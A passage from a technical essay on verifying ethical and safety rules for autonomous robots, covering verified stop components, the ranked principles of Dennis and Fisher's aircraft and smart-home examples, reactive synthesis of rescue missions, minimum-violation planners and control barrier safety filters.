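Some recent designs return to components that only stop the robot. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) adds one to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard software that nobody has formally verified. A very small agent runs alongside this software and has a single plan, to stop the robot when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within five centimetres. While a stop request is in force, another program between the navigation software and the wheels replaces every movement command with a command to stand still.

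Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to prove that whenever the agent believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. They used another tool, Dafny, to prove that a model of the program in between replaces the commands. The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express that, so they changed "immediately" to "eventually". Preventing a collision requires a deadline, because a robot moving at one metre per second covers five centimetres in a twentieth of a second. The agent's belief that the robot has stopped is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent's plan adds it after sending the stop command, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped.

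In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the limit, including when the experimenters moved obstacles into its path. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a robot stopped near a hazard may not be safe, and that they have no guarantee for the system as a whole. Stopping is a reasonable response for an inspection robot about to hit a wall, but it would not help a worker who was walking towards a hazard.

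*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to assess written descriptions of a robot arm's tasks. If the estimated risk is too high, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of carrying out the task. In an evaluation that used only simulated tasks, the classifier was right about 73% of the time and missed roughly a third of the unacceptable cases. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could not start a rescue, because it assesses the task the arm has been given and would not detect a person in danger whom the task description didn't mention.

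Even when engineers prove properties of single components, they still have to test the rest of the robot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop in which Dennis and Fisher took part, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. In one of its case studies, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm for catching space debris, and checked them with proofs and with monitors that track the system as it runs. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits on a physical test rig.

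## An emergency landing and a house that would not evacuate

The proof about the 2019 humanoid robot shows that its decision module applies Asimov's laws in the right order. The proof doesn't depend on the laws being good, and the researchers, who knew the laws' faults, used them only as a set of rules for testing. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher ask how to check that a machine's ethical rules are the ones its designers meant to give it. In one example, the rules for an uncrewed aircraft produced the landings its designers wanted. In the other, the rules for a smart home looked just as sensible but stopped the house from evacuating people during a fire at night.

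### Four principles and four places to land

The aircraft comes from research that Dennis and Fisher published with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster in 2016. Each ethical principle has the form Eφ, where φ is a logical formula such as "nobody gets hurt". The program treats making φ false and allowing φ to become false as equally unethical, as in Asimov's inaction clause. An ethical policy is a finite set of principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate each one.

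The aircraft's policy has four principles, listed here from the most serious to the least:

1. do not harm people (f₁)
2. do not harm animals (f₂)
3. do not damage the aircraft itself (f₃)
4. do not damage property (f₄)

Dennis's lecture slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023), explain how the program compares two plans. The program sets aside the principles that both plans violate, then compares the most serious remaining violation in each. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If those violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. A landing that wrecks the aircraft and a barn is therefore better than one that injures a cow.

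In the test scenario, the aircraft must make an emergency landing and has up to four sites to choose from. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) had described a similar landing with more detailed concerns, giving higher numbers to worse ones.

| Landing site | Principle violated | Concerns in the 2013 version |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Site not available |
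| Empty public road | Property | Critical infrastructure (4), low flying (2) |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low flying (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People | People (5), low flying (2) |

The researchers used a model checker to confirm that, for every combination of available sites, the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty field is available. They checked its other choices in the same way.

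Four sites give 16 combinations, few enough to work through by hand. In the eight that include the empty field, the aircraft lands there. Of the other eight, one has no site and one has only the field with people, where the aircraft then has to land. In the remaining six it lands on the road or among the power lines. Two of those six offer both, and the four principles rank them equally, because each landing violates only the ban on damaging property. Checking only that the aircraft prefers an empty field to a road would not reveal this tie. Under the 2013 concerns the road is better, because both landings endanger critical infrastructure but the power lines add a risk to objects on the ground.

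The check also depends on the labels in the table being correct. An empty road is labelled as a risk to property only. If a car might come round the bend, that label is wrong, but the checker would still confirm the aircraft's choice.

### A ranking printed upside down

The 2013 paper contains an accidental example of the problem. In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. It can turn left into the runway lights, right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on into the manned aircraft. In the text, hitting the manned aircraft has the worst rank, 4, and damaging the aircraft itself has the mildest, 1. The program listing reverses the order, with 1 for hitting the manned aircraft and 4 for damaging the aircraft itself.

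Dennis and colleagues report that the aircraft correctly turned left, so this is probably just a misprint. But a program that used the printed ranks and treated higher numbers as worse would steer straight into the manned aircraft. A proof that the program always chooses the least unethical plan would still succeed, because by those ranks it does, but running the scenario once would expose the mistake.

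A rescue robot should also not copy the aircraft's practice of using its ethical principles only when it has no ordinary plan left or its current plan isn't working. The aircraft's ordinary plans already comply with aviation rules, and the researchers assume that these plans are ethical. This approach is reasonable for an aircraft whose brakes have failed. But a person walking towards a hole does not interfere with a robot's plan to reach its goal, so the robot would carry on without using its principles.

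### The principle of double effect

The smart home ran on Juno, a system that can apply different ethical theories to the same situation. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues gave Juno control of the lights, a games console and the evacuation of the house. They tested a utilitarian version, which chose the option whose consequences had the highest total value, or utility, and a Kantian version, which rejected any option that used a person merely as a means. The Kantian version would not switch on the console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent watched television, but it would do so while the parent wrapped the children's presents. Because the Kantian theory only rejects options, the researchers used the utilitarian one to choose among those left.

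For both versions, the model checker AJPF proved

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate)),

which means that whenever the house believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. This is a useful check, although a house that ordered everyone out an hour late, or in complete darkness, would also pass it.

The house in the 2024 example used a third theory, the principle of double effect, which originated in Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. In a standard illustration, the principle permits a doctor to give a dying patient a painkiller that could shorten the patient's life, but not to kill the patient to end the pain.

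Dennis and Fisher's version gives a utility u to every action and consequence and lists which consequences each action is intended to have. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad: u(action) ≥ 0.
2. No intended consequence is bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. At least one intended consequence is good: u(c) > 0 for some intended consequence c.
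4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one: if x causes y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) < 0.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

Here, one thing "causes" another if both happen and the second would not have happened if the first had been switched off and everything else left alone.

### The fire at night

The model of the house contains a few common-sense mechanisms. The lights are on if the house turns them on. If the lights are on or it is daylight, people can see. If they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, they leave. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house. Dennis's slides add that a fire causes danger, which the printed example leaves out. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The calculations below give everything else a utility of zero.

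| What the house does | What happens | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | People stay in danger | 0 |
| Turns on the lights | People can see but stay in danger | −1 |
| Attempts an evacuation | People cannot see, so they stay in danger | 0 |
| Does both | People leave and are safe | 9 |

A utilitarian house would do both, but the principle of double effect forbids this. If the lights were off, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. Having the lights on is therefore a cause of their safety. Since having the lights on has negative utility, it is a bad means to a good end.

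The other three options, including doing nothing, are also forbidden because none has a total above zero. But Juno's published reasoning cycle defaults to doing nothing when no action is permissible. As *Implementations in Machine Ethics* points out, a decision not to act is also a moral decision. Here the programmers had made that decision in advance for every case in which the theory rejects all the options.

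Dennis and Fisher blame the ban on bad means. The printed example also fails two other conditions.

| Condition | Turning on the lights and evacuating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The action is not bad | Neither action has a listed utility, so both count as 0 | Pass |
| No intended consequence is bad | The lights being on is listed as intended, at −1 | Fail |
| Some intended consequence is good | The intended consequences are lights on (−1) and people leaving (0) | Fail |
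| No bad means to a good end | Lights on (−1) causes people to be safe (+10) | Fail |
| The total is positive | −1 + 10 = 9 | Pass |

A repair therefore has to deal with three failures. Dennis and Fisher are inclined to treat the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have a utility of 0 and the electricity −1. Using electricity is still bad, but it no longer causes anything good, because in the model people see by the light, not the electricity. It is also not an intended consequence. This removes two of the three failures.

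The house would still not evacuate, because none of its intended consequences is good. They include people leaving, which is worth 0, but not people's safety, which is worth +10. For the same reason, the printed rules would also forbid evacuation in broad daylight. Adding safety to the intended consequences of an evacuation would satisfy all five conditions as worded above. But the paper's formula for the second condition is stricter than its wording. It requires every intended consequence to have a utility above zero, so the lights and the people leaving, both worth 0, would still fail. Dennis and Fisher describe the printed example as simplified, so the program they ran may not have had all of these faults.

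The same problem could arise for a rescue robot. Suppose it can save someone by driving through a hazard that will damage its motors. If the designer gives "robot in hazard" a utility of −1, being in the hazard is a bad means to the rescue, and the principle forbids driving through it. If the designer gives the −1 to "motors damaged" instead, the damage is a side effect, and the principle permits the same action.

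### Checking the reasoning and checking the rules

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties that researchers can prove about such systems into two kinds. An implementation property states that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, as in the proof that the humanoid robot always makes the least bad choice. A scenario property states what the machine should do in a given situation, and so tests whether the designers chose the right rules. The smart home failed a scenario property. Its reasoner applied the principle of double effect correctly but reached a result its designers did not want.

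A scenario can be specific, such as one with four landing sites, or quite broad. For the house, the researchers tried to verify that it would choose to evacuate in every fire, regardless of the time of day or any other condition.

What the checker tests depends on what is varied. Dennis describes three searches for the aircraft. One left the plans unnamed and tried every combination of violated principles, which tests the reasoning regardless of the plans. Another fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, which tests the aircraft's behaviour in a recognisable emergency. The third varied whether each plan succeeded. Dennis and colleagues used it in 2013 for a case where an aircraft meets another head-on and turns right, as the rules require, but the other keeps approaching. The checker explored 54 states and confirmed that whenever the aircraft chose a plan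 that violated some concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious.

### Why approval is not enough

One proposal is to let a machine's stakeholders, the people it affects, approve a list of its values and priorities. If the program then follows that list, it is "correct by construction" and needs no further verification.

The house is Dennis and Fisher's counterexample. Every entry in its model looks reasonable on its own. Lighting has a small downside, safety has a large benefit, and people need to see before they can leave. A stakeholder would have had to work out how these entries interact with five conditions to notice that the house would never evacuate at night. The four researchers who wrote the 2021 paper missed the problem because they had not fully grasped what the theory implied, and after finding it they could not agree on a solution.

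More careful consultation might have helped, but Dennis and Fisher say this is not always possible, because a system may adapt to its users' values over time. They suggest that such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any new preference that conflicts with them. Dennis and colleagues had noted in 2021 that when a user's change breaks a property, the model checker can show the user a situation where the property fails, which is much easier to understand than a list of utilities.

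Their argument against only asking people to approve utilities is convincing, but approval is still needed, since somebody has to decide that a fire calls for an evacuation. People are probably better at judging behaviour than numbers, but they can only judge the scenarios that somebody thinks to include. The ethics statement in the 2021 paper raises the question of who is consulted about a machine's values and, more importantly, who is left out. The same question applies to a list of scenarios, because a person who uses a wheelchair might point out that being able to see the way out is not enough to leave the house.

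### Specifications from 2025 and 2026

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) checks ethical rules for errors before anyone runs a scenario. The rules use conditions that can be true to a degree, such as "the risk is high". The method translates them into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which rules can trigger which others, and uses it to detect missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. One sign of a missing rule is a condition that no other rule can make true. The smart-home example, as printed, has this fault, since the safety rule includes "danger in house" but nothing in the example produces it. The ban on evacuation has no such sign, because the rules behind it are consistent and connected.

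Other researchers build on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) classify a machine's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking to answer questions about the resulting behaviour.

Drechsler and Plump (2026) also rank principles in *Formal Raising*. They aim to use formal ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, and they have written a small program that uses these properties to compare actions. Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 30 for keeping commitments. The program starts at the highest priority and selects the action with fewer violations at the first level where two actions differ. If they never differ, it reports that the specification does not decide the case. Given the aircraft's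 four principles, the program would have reported the tie between the road and the power lines.

They also propose a timed property that requires assistance within a fixed number of steps after the system detects a threat to life. If a hazard blocks the rescue, every available action violates this property, so the actions tie at priority 100 and the robot chooses among them using its lower priorities. A robot that had promised to deliver a parcel would then continue the delivery, because that keeps a commitment.

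The program treats some properties as strict, and these override all the others, whatever their priorities. In the sample table, non-discrimination is strict and protecting life is not. If a robot beside a hole had to choose between saving one of two people by a discriminatory criterion and saving neither, it would save neither. Drechsler and Plump offer the table as an illustration and don't claim that its ranking is right, but a designer who copied it might not discover this consequence without trying the scenario.

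### Three rules for a blocked rescue

A designer who wants a robot to rescue people could start from any of three rules.

The no-harm rule is □¬harm, or "never let a person come to harm". The safe-path rule is □((danger ∧ safe path) → □¬harm), or "rescue whenever a safe path exists". The least-harm rule applies to each decision separately and requires the robot to choose an available action with the least predicted harm to the person.

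| Situation | No-harm rule | Safe-path rule | Least-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe path is open | Requires a rescue | Requires a rescue | Requires a rescue, if one is among the listed actions |
| The rescue is blocked, and the hazard would stop the robot | No action can guarantee compliance | Permits every action | Permits every action that ties for least harm |
| The rescue is blocked, but the robot could get through the hazard | Requires the robot to go through | Permits the robot to go through or stay out | Requires the robot to go through |
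| Nobody is in danger yet, but the robot's next move would block a later rescue | Forbids the move if the person could then fall | Permits the move | Permits the move if the robot predicts only one step ahead |

In 2015, Dennis and colleagues showed that the robot on the five-by-five grid could break the no-harm rule, but proved that it follows the safe-path rule and that its consequence engine follows a least-harm rule. A designer might be tempted to choose one of the last two rules just because a robot can satisfy it.

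Scenario checks give a reason for caution. Suppose stakeholders agree that in a blocked rescue the robot should shout a warning and get as close as it safely can. The safe-path rule permits this, but it also permits the robot to drive away in silence, or even to block the person's only way back from the edge. The least-harm rule forbids blocking the way back if the robot predicts that doing so would make things worse. It requires a shout only if shouting is on the list of actions and the simulator predicts that a warning may help. A simulator that assumes people walk in straight lines whatever they hear would rate shouting and silence equally.

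The scenarios also need to begin early enough. If every test starts with a person already at the edge of the hole, the robot can pass them all and still drive to the far corner of the grid before anyone reaches the edge. The hole then cuts it off from the person it may have to save. Only the no-harm rule forbids that move, and no robot can always keep that rule. A least-harm rule could also forbid it if the rule compared longer courses of action and allowed for people who might start walking. Juno considers only situations that one action can bring about, but Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) show how to extend ethical principles from single actions to whole plans.

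## Mission planners given an impossible rescue

In the cases so far, people wrote the robot's program first and checked it afterwards. In reactive synthesis, the designer writes only the requirements, and a computer program either builds a strategy that meets them or reports that none exists. The strategy is "reactive" because it responds to what the robot's sensors detect, such as a fire or a person.

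The designer also supplies a map and any assumptions about the surroundings. The full specification has the form

assumptions → requirements,

so the strategy has to meet the requirements on every trace where the assumptions hold. The program looks for one by solving a game, as in the calculation of a winning region. At each step the surroundings determine what the sensors detect, and the robot replies with a move.

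A simple rescue mission is to never enter a hazard and eventually reach the person:

□(robot not in hazard) ∧ ◇(robot reaches person).

Suppose four rooms lie in a row. The robot is in room 1, the person is waiting in room 4, and room 3 may be on fire. The robot moves one room per step and can tell whether room 3 is burning before entering it. Whether a strategy exists depends on what the designer assumes about the fire.

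| Assumption about the fire | Specification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It burns forever | Unsatisfiable | No trace meets both requirements |
| None | Unrealizable | The robot can cross if the fire goes out, but the fire may never go out |
| It is out again and again | Realizable | The robot waits in room 2 and crosses when the fire is out |

In the first row, the fire cuts the map in two, so the requirements contradict each other whatever the surroundings do. In the second row, the requirements are compatible, since both hold on a trace where the fire goes out. The specification is still unrealizable because no strategy meets both requirements under every permitted behaviour of the surroundings.

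A synthesis program that only reports "no strategy exists" gives the same answer in both cases, although the designer needs to respond to them differently. If the fire burns forever, the designer has to change the mission, the building or the robot. If it only might burn forever, finding out more about the fire may be enough.

### A tool that finds the conflicting requirements

*Explaining Impossible High-Level Robot Behaviors* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2012) describes a tool that makes this distinction and identifies the requirements at fault. The tool is part of LTLMoP, an open-source toolkit for planning robot missions. The user writes sentences in restricted English, such as "If you are sensing fire then do not living", and the toolkit translates them into temporal logic.

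Synthesis from general temporal logic formulas can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The toolkit accepts only a restricted class of formulas, for which the time grows with the cube of the number of states. Goals in this class must come true again and again, which suits patrols. A rescue robot can meet such a goal by reaching the person and staying there.

When synthesis fails, the tool first looks for contradictions among the starting conditions and the rules for a single step. Then it computes the counterstrategies, the ways the surroundings can stop the robot. A mission is unsatisfiable if the robot fails whatever the surroundings do, and unrealizable if it fails only against some of their behaviours.

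The tool also determines whether the robot fails through deadlock or livelock. In a deadlock, the robot has no move left that obeys the rules. In a livelock, it can keep moving forever without breaking a rule but can never reach one of its goals, as in the row of rooms with the permanent fire. The tool finds deadlocks by working backwards from the states with no permitted move. To identify the goal behind a livelock, it starts with no goals and adds them one at a time until synthesis fails. The last goal added is the one the robot can't achieve.

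In one example, a robot on the deck of a house has to get to the porch. It can go through the kitchen, or through the bedroom and then the living room. It may not enter the kitchen while it senses a person, or the living room while it senses a fire. The designer assumes that it never senses both at once, so at least one route is open at every moment.

The mission is still unrealizable, and the tool shows why through a game in which the user moves the robot and the program controls the sensors. While the robot is on the deck, the program reports a person, which closes the kitchen. If the user moves the robot to the bedroom, the person disappears and a fire closes the living room. If the user moves it back to the deck, the person reappears, and the cycle can repeat forever.

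This example shows a weakness in the safe-path rule, which requires a rescue whenever a safe path exists. If somebody on the porch needed help, a safe path to them would exist at every moment, but each path would close before the robot reached them. When hazards come and go, the rule should require a rescue only if a path stays safe for as long as the robot needs it.

The 2012 version of the tool often highlighted too much. For a livelock, it identified the goal but also highlighted every safety rule, including irrelevant ones such as a rule to keep the camera on. In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) reduced the explanation to a minimal core, a set of requirements that no strategy can meet together but that becomes achievable if the user drops any one of them.

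One way to find a core is to remove the safety rules one at a time and repeat the synthesis each time. The tool discards a rule if the mission is still impossible without it, and puts the rule back if the mission becomes possible. In one test, the robot had to cross a corridor but was not allowed to enter one area while it sensed a person. The tool discarded the camera rule and kept the ban on the area.

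A mission can have several cores, so dropping a rule from one of them may not be enough. Suppose permanent fires burn in two rooms of a corridor, and the specification bans each room separately. When the tool removes the first ban, the second still blocks the way, so the tool leaves the first out of the core it reports. A user who then lifts the second ban will find that the first still blocks the robot, and has to run the tool again.

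Repeating the synthesis for every rule can be slow. The tool can instead write out a fixed number of steps as one large formula in ordinary logic and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. If there is none, the solver returns a small set of conflicting clauses. The result depends on the number of steps. In the corridor, the robot could not reach the goal in eight steps even without the ban, so with eight steps or fewer the solver identifies only the map as the cause. With nine or more, it identifies the ban. Raman and Kress-Gazit knew of no efficient way to calculate the right number, and normally used 15.

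The examples in their papers cover each kind of failure.

| Mission | Conflict | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Start in the kitchen but avoid the kitchen | The robot breaks the ban at the start | Unsatisfiable, deadlock |
| Patrol a hospital room but avoid the hall that leads to it | The ban cuts the map in two | Unsatisfiable, livelock |
| Cross a corridor, but stay out of one area while sensing a person | The person may never leave | Unrealizable, livelock |
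| Follow a person but avoid the kitchen | The person may go into the kitchen | Unrealizable, livelock |
| Get from the deck to the porch | The person and the fire can alternate | Unrealizable, livelock |
| Play hide-and-seek | The sensors may report a find while the robot is still counting | Unrealizable, deadlock |

The hospital mission has the same structure as a rescue blocked by a permanent hazard, and the tool correctly identifies the starting place, the ban on the hall and the goal as the reasons the mission is impossible. Most calls to the SAT solver took less than a millisecond, though in one variant each took about a minute. All of these maps are small, and Raman and Kress-Gazit left a systematic comparison of the two methods on practical examples for later. With other colleagues, they also put the explanations into ordinary language. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman,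 Lignos and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a robot assistant in a hospital.

### Repairing the mission with an assumption

A designer can often make an unrealizable mission possible by assuming that the troublesome behaviour won't happen. In the house, the designer only needs to assume that whenever the fire burns, it eventually goes out. The robot waits in the bedroom until the fire goes out, enters the living room, and moves on to the porch at the next step even if the fire comes back.

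Some assumptions of this kind are fairly harmless. In the hide-and-seek mission, the robot counts while the other player hides, and it starts hiding once it has found them. The specification allowed the sensors to report a find during the count, which would have required the robot to hide and count at the same time. Raman and Kress-Gazit repaired the specification by adding one assumption for each of the robot's three roles, ruling out sensor reports that make no sense in that role.

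A program can also propose the repair. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* presents a method that automatically adds assumptions limiting what the surroundings may do and explains them to the user. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck, Konidaris and Kress-Gazit instead suggest new skills for the robot. Where a new skill is available, it seems the better repair for a blocked rescue, because a new assumption doesn't change the building, while a robot that learns to open a second door gains a route.

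The assumption that the fire eventually clears may be wrong or too weak. It sets no deadline for the fire to go out and doesn't specify how long it stays out. If two neighbouring rooms burn together, the robot needs both to stay clear for two steps in a row. A fire that goes out for only one step at a time satisfies the assumption but never lets the robot cross safely.

If the assumption is false, the specification is vacuously true, so the proof places no limit on what the robot does.

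Raman and Kress-Gazit give an example close to a rescue in *Automated Feedback For Unachievable High-Level Robot Behaviors*. A robot patrols a house, and whenever it finds a person, it must stay with them and radio for help. It also carries hazardous items out to the porch, and may be on the porch only while carrying one. The toolkit built a controller with 216 states for this mission, using the assumption that the robot never senses a person while it is on the porch. Without that assumption, a person could appear while the robot is on the porch empty-handed. The robot would then have to both stay with the person and leave the porch immediately.

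The assumption makes synthesis succeed, but someone could still be on the real porch. A reader told only that the controller is "correct by construction" might not realise that the proof excludes this case. The assumptions should therefore be stated with the guarantee, and the robot should check that they still hold as it works. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) covers what a robot can do after an assumption fails.

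A contradictory assumption can even make an impossible mission formally achievable. In another example from Raman and Kress-Gazit, the robot must visit the porch and must never enter it, and the designer assumes that the robot will both hear and not hear a whistle. Nothing can satisfy that assumption, so every strategy satisfies the specification, and the synthesis program returns a controller that leaves the robot where it started.

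A badly specified robot may also make the assumption false itself. Suppose the robot can hold a door open, and in the model the fire keeps burning as long as air comes through the door. The designer assumes that however long the fire burns, it eventually goes out. One strategy is to shut the door, wait for the fire to go out and cross to the person. Another, which satisfies the specification equally well, is to hold the door open forever. The fire then never goes out, so the assumption is false and the robot has met its specification without rescuing anybody.

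To test for this fault, the designer replaces the rescue with a goal that no robot could achieve, such as being in two rooms at once, and runs the synthesis again. If the program still returns a strategy, that strategy can only work by making an assumption false. Raman and Kress-Gazit's tool detects many such cases and warns the user. Specialists call a specification "well-separated" if the robot cannot force an assumption to fail. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on auditing synthesized robot supervisors, cites earlier work on this property and on "kind" controllers, which always leave the surroundings able to meet the assumptions, even when the robot could prevent that.

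### Breaking as few rules as possible

If no reasonable assumption makes the mission possible, synthesis ends without a strategy, but the robot is still in the building with a person to rescue. Other planners are designed to choose the right rule for the robot to break when it can't follow them all.

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle. It also cites the ranking of Asimov's laws. Its planner attaches a reward to each requirement and searches for the trace with the largest total reward.

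If the designer ranks n requirements and gives the i-th a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, each requirement is worth more than all the lower-ranked ones combined. With three requirements, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1, so meeting the first is worth more than meeting both of the others. With equal rewards, the robot would instead aim to meet as many requirements as possible.

The obvious method is to try every subset of the requirements and keep the best one that can be met, but with ten requirements this could take 1,024 searches. Tůmová and colleagues instead combine all the requirements into a single automaton, whose transitions carry the rewards, and search it once. The automaton's size can still grow exponentially with the combined length of the formulas.

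Their model has no opponent, and each move the robot makes has only one possible outcome, so the planner can't deal with a person who may walk either way. The model also treats each requirement as either met or broken on the whole trace, so a robot that has entered one burning room gets no further penalty for entering two others.

A finer planner has to measure how badly the robot breaks a rule. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version in which every rule carries a penalty and the planner minimises the penalties. Each step in the model also has a weight, typically its duration or length, so the planner can penalise the robot for the time it spends breaking a rule. In *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules*, Tůmová, Hall and colleagues (2013) study planning for a robot that has both a task and a set of safety rules.

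*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes rulebooks, a method that nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities, and each rule measures how badly a possible outcome violates it. The designer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules, which is useful when people disagree about how to rank two of them or no law settles it. But this can leave two outcomes unranked, and somebody then has to add priorities before the robot can choose between them. Censi and colleagues work out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it.

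### Three routes to the same person

An invented example shows the effect of the priorities. A robot has three routes, and every route that reaches the person crosses a hazard. For simplicity, the hazard damages the robot but never stops it.

| Route | Hazard cells crossed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Step 4 |
| B | 0 | Never |
| C | 3 | Step 3 |

A designer who wants the robot to avoid hazards and reach the person could rank these aims in at least three ways.

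| First priority | Second priority | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Cross as little hazard as possible | Arrive | B |
| Arrive at some time | Cross as little hazard as possible | A |
| Arrive as early as possible | Cross as little hazard as possible | C |

All three planners do what their designers specified, but one of them never rescues anybody. A designer might well put hazard avoidance first without meaning to abandon people, because the ranking matters only when a hazard blocks the rescue. Tests therefore need to include a blocked rescue.

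The yes-or-no rewards of 2013 are coarser. If "never enter a hazard" is worth 2 and "eventually reach the person" is worth 1, route B wins with 2 points. If the values are reversed, A and C both earn 2, so the rewards don't favor the route with less hazard. A rulebook that measures hazard cells and arrival time but doesn't rank the two rules can't eliminate any route, because each route beats each of the others on one of the two measures.

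Another option is to add everything up. Let each step cost 1, each hazard cell cost w, and never arriving cost 10. The totals are then

A: 4 + w  B: 10  C: 3 + 3w.

Route C is optimal when w is below 1/2, A when w is between 1/2 and 6, and B when w is above 6. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) likewise calculates the cost of a violation from costs that the user supplies. Whoever chooses w is deciding how much damage to the robot a rescue is worth, and it is hard to tell from the number 6 that the robot will abandon people if w goes any higher.

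None of these orderings accounts for when the person will come to harm. If the person falls at step 4, before the robot can reach them by route A, then "arrive at some time, with as little hazard as possible" sends the robot through a hazard to somebody it can no longer save. The first priority should be to arrive by the deadline, and the second should be to minimize hazard.

| Latest useful arrival | Routes in time | Choice |
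|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | None | B |
| Step 3 | C | C |
| Step 4 or later | A and C | A |

Under this rule, the robot takes each of the three routes in the situation where it makes sense. It takes the most dangerous route only when no other is fast enough, and it stays out of the hazard when even that route is too slow. But the rule requires a reliable deadline. If the person might have three steps or four, only route C covers both cases.

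### The probability of success, then partial success

Robots often don't know in advance which doors are locked or which corridors are on fire. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) handles this uncertainty with a model in which an action can have several outcomes, each with a known probability. A requirement is "co-safe" if a robot can complete it in a finite number of steps, such as visiting a list of rooms.

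Lacerda and colleagues' planner first maximises the probability of completing the whole mission. Among strategies that tie, it maximises progress towards completion, and it breaks any remaining ties by cost. They evaluated it on a robot that has to visit a set of rooms, some of which may turn out to be inaccessible.

The second aim matters a great deal when the mission is impossible. Suppose people are waiting in three rooms, one of which cannot be reached. Every strategy then has zero probability of visiting all three, so a planner with only the first aim would have no reason to leave its starting place. With the second aim as well, it goes to the other two rooms.

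The strict order can still give a bad result when complete success is barely possible. For example, one strategy might have a 2% chance of reaching all three people and otherwise reach nobody, while another always reaches two people but never the third. The planner chooses the first because 2% is more than zero, although it reaches 0.06 people on average and the second reaches two.

That is a fault in the mission as much as in the planner. "Visit all three rooms" is a sensible goal for a cleaning robot that will try again tomorrow. For a rescue, the designer could instead make each person a separate goal and maximise the expected number of people reached. But if one person is much harder to reach than the others, the robot may never set off towards that person, and the designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

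## A safety filter that stops the robot at the edge of the hazard

A planner that ranks avoiding hazards above reaching the person may never set off. Many robots have the same priorities in a lower layer of software, which corrects the motor commands many times a second. This layer deals with continuous motion rather than moves between rooms or squares, so it has to choose a speed and a direction at every moment.

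A safety filter adjusts the commands of an ordinary controller, which proposes how the robot should move toward its goal and may ignore hazards altogether. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the filter changes the command as little as it can while meeting a safety condition, whatever the controller's design. When a hazard lies straight ahead, the smallest sufficient change may be to replace the command with zero.

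### A speed limit near the hazard

The safety condition usually comes from a control barrier function, a number h that depends on the robot's state. It is positive outside the hazard, zero on the edge and negative inside. The simplest choice for h is the robot's distance from the edge. The filter then requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The robot may approach the hazard, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it must approach, and at the edge it may not approach at all. If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which cannot be negative if the robot starts outside the hazard. The condition therefore does the work of an invariant in a safety proof.

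For a robot that can change its velocity instantly, this limits how fast it may approach the edge. With α equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from two metres away and at up to 10 cm/s from ten centimetres away. It can move along the edge or away from it at any speed.

If u is the command and u₀ is what the controller proposed, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle:

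minimise |u − u₀|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

A heavier robot needs a more complicated barrier because it cannot stop at once, so distance alone does not show whether it still has room to brake. When the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors, there may be no safe command that the motors can carry out. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems, they give tests that certify in advance where such a command exists.

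Another common design puts the goal into the same calculation. It uses a second function, V, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and solves

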